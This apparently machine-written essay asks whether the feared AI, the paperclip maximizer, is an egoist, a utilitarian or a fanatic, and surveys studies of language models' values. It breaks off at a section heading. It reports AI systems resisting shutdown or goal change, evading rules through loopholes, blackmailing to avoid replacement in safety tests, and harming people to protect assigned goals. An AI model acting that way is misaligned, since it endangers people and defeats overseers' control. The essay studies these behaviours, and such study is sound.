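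Tarsney notes that Gallow and Thorstad mostly find that convergence lacks support, and don't claim to have refuted it. He offers a partial defence of it. In his model, an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but he draws its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome, and so without favouring welfare. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would accept at least some small risk to get there. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because a surviving agent can usually do other things or do nothing, which brings about what would have happened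 without it.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what such agents will choose. For example, an agent might choose between two positions, each of which could lead to any of four outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a one-third chance. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a one-half chance, leaving each of the others with one sixth. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will prefer the first position, while an agent that cares only about getting one particular outcome will prefer the second. Ranking these positions by power therefore can't predict the choice without some information about what the agent wants.

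The difficulty shrinks as an agent comes closer to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. No expected utility maximizer can do better than having absolute power, so even agents with very different goals will find it attractive, unless they already expect to do very well or pursuing it would mean giving up too much. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence about machines in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power. We learn more from it if a machine has a good chance of overpowering everyone else.

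## Is the feared machine an egoist, a utilitarian or neither?

The chess robot gives the roboticist's welfare no weight when it locks the laboratory door. A natural reply to the critics is that the robot is an egoist, nearly the opposite of a utilitarian, because it pursues its own goal and treats everyone else as a tool or an obstacle. On this view, people who fear such a machine fear selfishness on a very large scale.

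The reply is right that the robot is indifferent to us, but pursuing "its own goal" doesn't by itself make a machine selfish. A soldier who dies to save his comrades is also pursuing his own goal, because he wants to save them. To tell whether the machine is selfish, we also need to know what its goal is about.

### The sociopath and the corporation

Omohundro encouraged the egoist reading when he wrote that his robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He gave an estimate that sociopaths are 4 per cent of the population but more than half of those convicted of serious crimes, and added that laws and enforcement usually keep them from causing harm.

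He wants machines to care about other people, and he doesn't think rules can easily replace that concern. In an article for the Australian magazine Issues, which he posted on his website, Self-Aware Systems, the robot discovers that people walk away from cash machines carrying money. Its designers give it a revulsion to being within ten feet of one, so it robs people from just outside that distance. When they teach it not to take things by force, it hires other people to do so. Someone with ordinary sympathy for the victims would not look for ways around these rules.

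In the same article, Omohundro says the drives will also appear in rational animals, humans, corporations and political groups that have simple goals. Omohundro later added committees, insect hives and bacteria. The drives belong to whatever system is trying to accomplish something, and its members don't have to be selfish. A hive can protect itself even though a worker bee may die when it stings an intruder.

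The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, thinks the idea of the feared machine came from the corporation. He starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries, destroys civilization and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang believes technologists find this plausible because they are used to companies that behave the same way. He writes that every technology start-up would like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly, and that when technologists try to imagine superintelligence, they come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

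Chiang accepts that the fear is probably sincere, but he thinks it reflects the technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. He would rather people worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* makes the same comparison without dismissing the danger. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

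Chiang's reading competes with the charge of utilitarianism. Watkins saw Yudkowsky's habit of counting lives in the imaginary machine, while Chiang sees a billionaire's pursuit of market share. If the same machine resembles both, the resemblance is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes a similar complaint in his Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that companies and dangerous AIs have something in common. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, politics for winning elections and capitalism for money, and all of them leave out much of what people care about. Facebook's employees know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander denies that this resemblance makes the fear of AI absurd, just as the resemblance between fusion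 power plants and stars doesn't make fusion power plants impossible.

Alexander also shows how easy it is to produce such diagnoses. In his parody, Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because he was a superstar whose fame helped the sciences drain resources from the humanities. Alexander adds that the theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago, and that Silicon Valley took an interest later. Neither this history nor Chiang's diagnosis settles whether the prediction is true.

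Chiang's one argument about the machine itself is that a really intelligent AI would have "insight", meaning the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He argues that such an AI would see that turning the whole Earth over to strawberries does no good to anybody, including the AI. This would be a good argument against an egoist, which would stop once it noticed that strawberries were doing nothing for it. But a machine whose only final goal is to have more strawberries could fully understand that the fields are bad for it and still have no reason to stop planting.

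### What egoism requires

Rational egoism is the view that each agent has most reason to do what is best for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) sets out several accounts of what "best for itself" could mean. On one account, my self-interest is the satisfaction of my desires, usually only those that concern me, such as a desire for my own pleasure. On another, it is having certain good things, such as knowledge, whether or not I want them.

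The restriction to desires that concern me is essential, because if self-interest included the satisfaction of every preference, everyone who acted intentionally would be acting in their own interest. The article contrasts a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the others with one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want to do, so the unrestricted definition wrongly counts them as equally selfish. Both also pursue their own goals, so the fact that a machine pursues its own goals does not establish whether it is selfish.

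The machine does resemble an egoist in how it would treat people weaker than itself. An egoist has reason to keep promises to those who can help or hurt it, because they will stop cooperating if it cheats. It has no such reason with people who can do neither. The Encyclopedia contrasts this with the ordinary duty to save a drowning person when doing so is easy, which holds even if neither the victim nor any onlooker could ever return the favour. Bostrom's pi machine has no such duty among its goals, so like the egoist, it cooperates only while cooperation is useful to it. If it takes over a power station, it makes little difference to the people who relied on the electricity whether it did so for itself or for the decimals of pi.

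### Goals that mention the agent

Philosophers ask more exactly what a goal is about by distinguishing "agent-relative" from "agent-neutral" reasons. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970, calling the two kinds "subjective" and "objective". Parfit introduced the newer terms in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, and Nagel later adopted them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a reason is agent-relative in Nagel's version if its general statement has to refer back to the person who has it. Otherwise it is agent-neutral.

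Suppose that phoning a friend would make her happy. My reason to phone might be just that somebody would be happier, in which case I would have as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. If p is any person and A any action, the general principle is

If A will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote A.

The condition after "if" doesn't mention p, so the reason is agent-neutral. But perhaps it matters that she is my friend. The principle is then

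If A will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to promote A.

Here the condition does mention p, so the reason is agent-relative. Replacing "make someone happy" with "increase welfare" gives a utilitarian principle, which is agent-neutral, while replacing it with "increase p's welfare" gives egoism, which is agent-relative. In Parfit's terms, an agent-neutral theory gives everybody the same aims, while egoism gives Ann the aim of looking after herself and Ben the aim of looking after himself.

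We can sort the machines' goals in the same way. "Let there be more paperclips" doesn't mention the agent, so it is agent-neutral. "Let me survive" and "maximize my reward" do, so the reward maximizer that Roff described as a utilitarian has an egoist's kind of goal. The chess robot's goal is agent-relative if it is to win games itself, but if the goal is for programs like it to win, having a copy play may satisfy it just as well. Omohundro noticed this when he wrote that the robot might want to replicate itself, "depending on how its values are encoded".

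The paperclip maximizer's aim can be agent-neutral even if the machine acts on the principle "p has reason to promote p's goals", which mentions p. The Encyclopedia makes a similar point about the view, held by some philosophers, that all reasons come from desires. That view is about what makes something a reason, and it doesn't settle whether the reasons are relative or neutral. A person who wants everyone to be happy can have a neutral aim even if she has reason to pursue it only because she wants it.

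The paperclip goal is relative only in the sense that it gives a reason to those who have it. You and I have no reason to make paperclips just because a machine wants them. Utilitarians differ importantly from the machine in thinking that everyone ought to promote welfare, including people who don't care about it. The paperclip maximizer's goal resembles the utilitarian's in form, but the machine may have no moral theory and needn't think that anyone, itself included, ought to make paperclips.

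### Would it give its resources away?

A numerical example can show whether the difference affects behaviour. Suppose agent A holds 10 units of resources and gets one unit of output from each, while agent B would get two from each. "Output" means whatever A cares about, which is welfare if A is an egoist or a utilitarian, and paperclips if A is a paperclip maximizer.

An egoist in A's position keeps the resources, because it gets 10 units of welfare by keeping them and zero by giving them away. It might hand them over if B promised it 11 of the 20 units in return. If A and B are both paperclip maximizers, A hands everything over and needs nothing in return, because B would make 20 clips where A would make 10, and it doesn't matter to A who makes them. A utilitarian also gives the resources away if B would gain twice as much welfare from them.

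The result changes if B is a human who would gain 20 units of welfare but make no paperclips. The paperclip maximizer now gives nothing, because giving would yield no clips and keeping would yield 10. The utilitarian still gives, because it values the human's welfare. The same goal can therefore make a paperclip maximizer completely generous to its own kind and completely ruthless to humans.

In practice, A may doubt whether B shares its goal. If q is the probability that B will use the resources for paperclips, giving them away has an expected value of 20q clips, which is more than 10 only if q is above one half. Omohundro expects copies of a system to go on protecting themselves because each will be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. An observer could easily mistake this for selfishness, and to tell the difference would have to see how the machine behaved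 once it became confident in the others.

### Would it sacrifice itself?

Like the soldier who throws himself on a grenade, a paperclip maximizer would sometimes sacrifice itself. Suppose it can keep running and make 10 more paperclips, or shut down and free enough power for another paperclip maximizer to make 30. It would shut down, because it has reason to keep running only if that leads to more paperclips. If no other raw material were left, it would also have reason to let the other machine melt it down for wire.

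An egoist refuses, since it would lose 10 units of welfare and gain nothing. So does a machine that wants to maximize its own reward, or one that simply wants to survive, however much the others would gain. A utilitarian accepts if the 30 units the others would gain are units of welfare.

| Agent A | B is a machine of A's kind that would get twice the output | B is a human who would gain twice the welfare but make no clips | Shutting A down would let another machine of its kind produce three times as much |
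|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | Keeps | Keeps | Refuses |
| Reward maximizer | Keeps | Keeps | Refuses |
| Paperclip maximizer | Gives | Keeps | Shuts down |
| Utilitarian | Gives | Gives | Shuts down |

A paperclip maximizer would sacrifice itself to save a paperclip factory, but this doesn't make it any nobler, because it would sacrifice someone else for the same reason. It has neither the egoist's special concern for itself nor any concern for others.

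The difference affects how such machines could be controlled. A thousand egoistic machines with identical programs would have competing goals, so their overseers might be able to play them off against each other or reward one for reporting another. Paperclip maximizers would all share one goal, and threats might also work less well on them. An egoist that enjoys its life fears being switched off, but a paperclip maximizer would object only to the loss of paperclips, which may be very small if its copies carry on. Omohundro's hope that laws and enforcement can restrain machines as they restrain sociopaths therefore depends partly on which kind of machine is involved.

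### Present aims

Parfit's book also contrasts two theories of rationality that help us find a better label. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books explains the self-interest theory as the view that it is rational for each of us to make our life as a whole go as well as possible. The rival present-aim theory is that it is rational to do whatever will best achieve our current aims. The theories can coincide, for instance if someone's only present aim is for their own life to go well. Parfit thought that most people had believed the self-interest theory for more than two thousand years, according to the abstract of *Parfit's P*, and that they were wrong.

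Suppose I know I will want a good pension when I am old, but I don't care about it now. The self-interest theory implies that I should start saving if this will make my life go better overall. The present-aim theory doesn't, because saving serves none of the aims I have today.

The same contrast applies to a machine that has $1,000 and can't stop an engineer from changing its goal tonight from making paperclips to collecting stamps. If its self-interest consists in getting what it wants over its whole existence, an egoistic machine would set money aside for stamps, whereas a paperclip maximizer would spend all of it on paperclips today.

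Suppose the engineer offers to replace the machine's desire with one so easy to satisfy that it would always have everything it wanted. An egoist should accept because it would be better off, but the paperclip maximizer would refuse because it judges the offer by its present aim, not by how well off it would be.

The paperclip maximizer acts as the present-aim theory recommends, with an aim that doesn't refer to the machine itself. Parfit preferred a critical version of the theory, on which some aims can be irrational in themselves. His example was indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. The machine fits a simpler version that takes the agent's aims as given. That version would also fit an egoistic machine, whose present aim is its own welfare, and a utilitarian one. It describes how Omohundro's and Bostrom's agents choose, but not what their aims are.

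"Fanatic" is a closer everyday word for the feared machine than "egoist". A fanatic may live modestly and die willingly for a cause, yet give no thought to the people in the way.

### The case for calling it a utilitarian

Many critics also picture a utilitarian as something close to a fanatic who wants as much as possible of one impersonal thing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this comparison in his 2024 essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer). Carlsmith takes the danger from AI seriously, but he finds that the machine "looks a lot like" a total utilitarian, since its only aim is to fill the universe with a single, highly efficient pattern. He grants that the worry about AI also covers other goals, such as curing cancer or some untidy mixture of aims left over from training, but says the AIs in Yudkowsky's discussions still somehow tend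 to look rather utilitarian.

Carlsmith also argues that a utilitarian with enough power would have the same problem as the paperclip maximizer, because human bodies are a very inefficient way to produce pleasure. The same matter and energy could become "hedonium", which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. A utilitarian who could make hedonium might have to use our atoms, so Carlsmith calls utilitarianism "omnicidal", at least in principle.

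Suppose eight billion people have 100 units of welfare each, or 800 billion in all, and the resources they use could instead produce 10 trillion units as hedonium. A utilitarian would count the 800 billion as a loss but still kill everyone to make the hedonium, because the total would rise by 9.2 trillion. If the hedonium would contain only 500 billion units, the utilitarian would leave everyone alone. A paperclip maximizer would kill them all for one extra paperclip in either case. The utilitarian therefore gives human welfare a weight that the paperclip maximizer doesn't, but this won't protect people if something else can produce pleasure efficiently enough.

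Carlsmith notes that some opponents of utilitarianism face the same difficulty. Many people believe that killing is wrong even when it would do somewhat more good than harm, but permissible if enough is at stake. If that threshold is finite, enough hedonium will exceed it. An absolute prohibition avoids the problem, but also forbids killing one person to save a billion.

These points count against the simple reply that the feared machine is an egoist. In both tests, the paperclip maximizer differs from the utilitarian only in the case of the human who makes no clips. The critics are right that the best-known example in the debate has a goal that, like the utilitarian's, is impersonal, additive and unlimited.

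The convergence thesis covers selfish agents, impersonal ones and utilitarian ones. A machine that wants to survive or to maximize its own reward has an egoist's goal, yet it has as much use for resources as a paperclip maximizer does. If the best-known example were a machine that hoards reward, the charge of utilitarianism would sound much less natural, though the prediction would be the same.

Calling two agents utilitarians can also hide serious conflicts between them, because an impersonal goal brings peace only between agents who have exactly the same one. In a companion essay on trusting other people's values, Carlsmith observes that egoists are famously at odds with each other, because Bob wants things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. He suggests that utilitarians, despite their common aim, could also conflict if they came to hold slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure.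 Each group would want to fill the universe with its own kind of hedonium, and might regard the other's as little better than paperclips.

### Machines that maximize pleasure

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses machines that maximize happiness to illustrate failure. If he had simply projected a utilitarian ideal onto his machines, we might expect him to treat these as successes. He describes a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so has to find a utility function that captures it. Bostrom says that similar difficulties would arise for justice, freedom or human rights, so happiness is only his example.

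He begins with a machine whose goal is to make us smile, which it does by paralysing our faces into grins. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they try "make us happy" instead, the machine could put electrodes in our pleasure centres and leave us on a permanent "bliss loop", as the philosopher John Danaher explains in his summary for the think tank IEET. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, points out that the machine would know what its programmers meant, but that its goal is what they wrote.

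Some hedonists would have to disagree that the bliss loop is a failure. If pleasure is the only good, the electrodes supply it, much as Nozick's experience machine would. Bostrom's hedonium case gives even a hedonist reason to worry. Bostrom supposes that, to produce as much pleasure as it can with its resources, the AI builds digital minds and leaves out every mental faculty that isn't essential for pleasure. It might drop memory and language and keep only the circuits for reward. If its definition of pleasure is slightly wrong, it may leave out something that pleasure requires and fill the universe with circuits that feel nothing.

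The case is harder if the AI is right about what pleasure is. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) discusses a passage in which Bostrom imagines an AI converting the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Simulating human brains wouldn't be the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so Bostrom writes that "a likely consequence is that we all die". Some people would welcome being replaced by hedonium, but Bostrom is reluctant to make the sacrifice. He suggests a compromise in which the AI could turn almost everything into hedonium while people kept a small part of the universe. This would achieve nearly as much good at far less loss to us.

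A strict utilitarian can't accept Bostrom's proposal to leave people a small share of the resources. If people keep one billionth, the AI can still produce 99.9999999 per cent of the possible pleasure. But the utilitarian compares totals, and the last billionth would contain far more pleasure as hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) than as human lives. Anyone who prefers the compromise must care about something besides the total, such as our own survival or the claims of people who already exist. The proposal therefore gives up the exclusive concern with a total that made the utilitarian resemble the paperclip maximizer.

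### Being nice to neighbours

Carlsmith thinks that decent people have a trait, which he calls niceness, that the paperclip maximizer and the pure utilitarian both lack. Nice people give other people's preferences some weight in their own right, even when they would prefer the world to be different. He mentions an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, whose society practises something like factory farming. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Fridman, being nice, presumably wouldn't slaughter them all to escape. On Carlsmith's account, the aliens' desire not to die is itself a reason not to kill them.

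Utilitarians could reply that they can take preferences into account too. Some, known as preference utilitarians, want to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Carlsmith finds the idea attractive at first but thinks it goes too far. If only preferences count, then a sadist's preferences count too, and so do a paperclip maximizer's.

He shows what niceness adds by imagining a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their own money on filling their garages and back gardens with them. Their goal is roughly the same as the machine's, but they are no danger to anyone. A strict utilitarian might be a worse neighbour. If Jim spends his evenings drunk in front of bad television when he would get more pleasure from Mozart, a strict utilitarian thinks that is a pity, and a powerful enough one might intervene. Most of us think that what Jim does at home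 is largely his own business.

Carlsmith then supposes that the sect grows rich through honest trade, until its members control most of the future's resources. Everyone else remains safe and has plenty of room to live as they like, but the sect turns distant galaxies into paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from a machine killing everyone and taking what they have, because the sect has competed fairly for things that belonged to nobody. The paperclip goal explains the killing only when combined with a willingness to ignore other people's boundaries, which a selfish or utilitarian machine could also have.

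Building respect for boundaries into a machine may be difficult. As Carlsmith reads him, Yudkowsky expects that if rules are added to an AI's goal, the AI will look for the nearest action the rules don't forbid. Omohundro's robot did this when it stood just over ten feet from the cash machine.

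## Whose interests do today's AI models weigh?

Researchers ask today's language models whose life to save or how to divide a sum of money. They want to find out whether a model's choices give everyone's welfare equal weight, as a utilitarian's would, favour the model itself, as an egoist's would, or fit neither pattern. From the answers, we can judge whether either label suits current models. Nobody has built a paperclip maximizer, and the answers can't show whether a future system will be a maximizer, because that depends on how developers train it and what they let it do.

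### Reading a utility function off choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes pick the same letter whatever it stands for. GPT-4o, for example, picked "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. Mazeika and colleagues read this as indifference, because GPT-4o consistently took the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000.

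They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the probability is one half. If they differ by one unit and the square root is also one, it is about 84 per cent.

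This worked better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle, like the preferences of Omohundro's traveller among Memphis, New York and Chicago. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of the outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. But as with the chess robot, orderly preferences can be about anything, so one has to look at the trade-offs to find out whose interests count.

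For these, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantities. They found that the utility of N units of some good X, such as lives saved in one country, often fits the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

with a and b estimated separately for each good. Suppose the curve is ln N for one country and ln N + 2.3 for another. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten lives in the first country have the same utility as one in the second. That was roughly GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives. It also traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

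Mazeika and colleagues call this last result selfish, and it is some evidence that GPT-4o favours itself. But an egoist gives other people's welfare no weight for its own sake, and GPT-4o gave it considerable weight in its choices. GPT-4o also put the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans, which an egoist would have no reason to do. The choices fit utilitarianism no better, since a utilitarian counts a Japanese life and an American life equally and GPT-4o did not.

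The shape of the curve also counts against the utilitarian reading. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A utilitarian would count nine extra lives in the first case and 9,000 in the second. This is weaker evidence than the unequal exchange rates, because the utility scale comes from how consistently a model picks one option, so the curve may partly reflect difficulty telling large numbers apart.

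Newer models show similar inequalities. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports a 2026 experiment in which seven models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians. In *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, the blogger Arctotherium tried a similar method on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 treated most racial groups almost equally but valued white lives one-twentieth as much as the others. Only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian across race and sex.

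The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers even newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it has them rank prominent people, companies and countries. One of its questions is which of two people the model would rather see gain influence. A utilitarian could strongly prefer one of them while counting both people's welfare equally, so the rankings don't establish whether the newest models are impartial.

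### Different wording, different values

The question in *Utility Engineering* presents each option as an observation about the state of the world, so a model might be judging what else the observation implies. If it reads that doctors have saved someone in a very poor country, it might infer that hospitals there have improved, and prefer that outcome without valuing the patient's life more. Critics who reworded the question found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

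In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how context affects the choices of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model the same choices among 50 outcomes in five settings. In one, the model was given only the question. In the others, it was supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model made 122,500 choices.

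The broad order hardly changed across the five settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. The exchange rates varied much more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was about two and a half times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly four times. Human lives and the model's own preservation were among the least stable categories.

For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three settings. It would be odd to call a person an egoist if they put themselves first only when writing school essays. Trhlik and colleagues don't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects, so Claude may have been predicting what belongs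 in such an essay.

Economists have run a different kind of test, in which a model divides a sum of money between itself and someone else. An egoist who wanted the money would keep it all. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits, and estimated that the models were more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments. An equal split is compatible with utilitarianism if money does more good to whoever has less, but a strong aversion to inequality for its own sake is not, since it can favour an equal split with a smaller total. Wording mattered here too, and hiding the social side of the game moved choices towards the larger payoff. Giving money away is also no sacrifice for a model, because it has nothing to spend the money on.

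### Concern for all and willingness to harm

Psychologists separate two parts of utilitarian thinking. Impartial beneficence means helping strangers as readily as ourselves and our families, and instrumental harm means harming an innocent person for the greater good. Someone can easily accept one and reject the other. For example, a charity worker might give away most of her salary but never be willing to push someone off a bridge to save others.

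*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures support for impartial beneficence with five statements and support for instrumental harm with another four. The first set includes the statement that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need if it could help others a great deal. The second includes the statement that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. Each model rated its agreement with every statement from 1 to 7, ten times under each of six versions of the instructions, giving 540 answers per model. The comparison group was 282 people, most of whom had been to college.

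| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |

A convinced utilitarian would score high on both measures, but none of the models that gave consistent answers did. They all averaged below 4, the midpoint of the scale, on instrumental harm. Yi 6B, a small model, was the only one to score above lay people on both measures, and even it leaned slightly against harming some to help others.

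Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence. This is true of the small models, but GPT-4 was no more impartial than the lay sample, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5 were less impartial. These larger models' low scores don't show that they are egoists, because many people who care about others deny that keeping spare money is wrong, and no statement on the scale sets the model's own interests against anyone else's. All 15 models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

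Models still seem reluctant to cause harm. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, reports that by default they avoid direct harm even when causing it would reduce total harm. They shifted towards utilitarian choices only when explicitly told which principles to follow, and they were worse at applying utilitarian principles than simple prohibitions. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 when the instructions included prohibitions such as avoiding direct personal harm, but between 0.72 and 0.93 when they had to compare the share of people harmed under each option.

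In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) put two dilemmas to four OpenAI models, using four wordings of each dilemma and repeating each wording 100 times. In the trolley problem, you can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge version, you can save the five only by pushing someone into the trolley's path. An earlier study had suggested that models trained to reason before answering were more utilitarian.

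GPT-4o answered yes 14 per cent of the time when he asked whether "I" should pull the lever, and mostly refused or gave no clear answer. It answered yes 99 per cent of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, and the other three models also nearly always answered yes to that wording. But many opponents of utilitarianism would pull the lever too, since the one person's death is a side effect of saving the five.

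The footbridge case is therefore the better test, and its results were mixed. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing under any wording. The reasoning model o3-mini endorsed it in 2 per cent of answers when the prompt only named the dilemma, mostly because it refused to reply, and in 71 per cent when the prompt described the scene. For o3, the figures were 5 and 43 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's endorsements rose from 0 to 92 per cent when Himmelreich changed the described version to ask whether pushing was permissible instead of "should I". However, this model also answered yes to the trolley question when he reversed the meanings of yes and no, so its answers may not reflect a view at all.

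Even if a model consistently chose to push one person to their death to save five, that wouldn't show that it is impartially concerned for everyone, because someone who doesn't much mind killing would also find that choice easy. Himmelreich cites research in which people who gave utilitarian-looking answers to such dilemmas tended to have egocentric or antisocial attitudes.

### Do models act on what they choose?

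A utilitarian, an egoist and a paperclip maximizer would all want to bring about the outcomes they prefer. A model that picks "A" over "B" may have no such tendency. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in the seven-model experiment mentioned above. They fitted utilities that predicted about 94 per cent of held-out choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese, in an imaginary competition. If a model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of a particular group.

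Other models judged the work without knowing what was at stake. Across 8,400 comparisons, work done for an outcome the model preferred won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard beat work on the same task without it 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the stakes altogether. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work that had no cause attached.

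Models' preferences affect some of their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to compare 72 entities and, in separate conversations, to advise a user on which to give money to. The two rankings were almost identical, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, and the models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low. Preferences had weaker effects on the quality of the models' work. When correct answers on a reading test would supposedly earn money for an entity, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required the models to act as agents. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that how long models persist in such a task can depend on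 who receives the resulting donation.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied games in which a player's own payoff conflicts with other players' payoffs or with the environment. They assigned each model a persona, so the results don't show its default concern for itself. But preferences estimated from 15 standard tests didn't consistently predict how the same model and persona played. Behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in another better than the tests did. Watching how a model shares something is therefore probably a better way to find out whether it is selfish than asking how much it cares about others.

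### Harm in defence of a goal

In some safety tests, models have behaved in ways that look like self-preservation, such as blackmailing an executive to avoid being replaced. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, treat such cases as conflicts between keeping a goal someone has given the model and avoiding harm. Such a goal, like the paperclip maximizer's, need not have anything to do with the model's own welfare.

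Jaipersaud and Creager studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They had it compare goals by how bad it would be to lose them, and harms by how severe they were. The resulting scales ran from short delays and routine disruptions to life-threatening injuries and 100 deaths. They then paired goals with harms and asked the model to choose between doing the harm to keep the goal and refusing and losing the goal. The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important, and less willing when the harm was more severe. Adding the two scores explained more than half of the variation in its willingness across cases the researchers had held back.

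Qwen's choices depended substantially on how important it had judged the goal and how bad it had judged the harm. This is closer to how a consequentialist decides than to how an egoist does, since an egoist would care about what losing the goal meant for itself. But it doesn't make Qwen a utilitarian, because most people who reject utilitarianism also think a small harm is easier to justify when a lot is at stake.

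The conditions were very artificial. In the simplest version, the model read a few lines and answered with a single letter. In the most elaborate, it worked through a fictional mailbox and had to discover the conflict itself. Adding a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse. Harmful actions were more common when it responded through a software tool than when it replied in ordinary text. They were rarer when it had to search for the facts, mostly because it often didn't get far enough to either do the harm or refuse.

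Jaipersaud and Creager therefore split the usual measure, the share of all runs that end in harm, into the share that reach a decision and the share of those decisions that are harmful. In an invented example, one model reaches a decision in a fifth of runs and chooses blackmail in half of those, while another reaches a decision in every run and chooses blackmail in a tenth. Both have a blackmail rate of 10 per cent, but if the first model got better at reading its mail, it would reach more decisions and could blackmail in up to half of all runs.

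## Must one be a utilitarian to think the danger matters?

Torres, Crary, and Cremer and Kemp mostly criticize how much importance people give to the danger from AI, not the prediction that machines would seek resources. Roughly, they think an AI catastrophe outranks poverty or climate change only if we add up the welfare of enormous numbers of people who don't exist yet. They are right that one influential argument depends on this sum. But people who reject that argument can have other reasons to care about the danger, and these reasons lead to different answers about how much to spend and how long to wait.

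### Ten trillion lives a second

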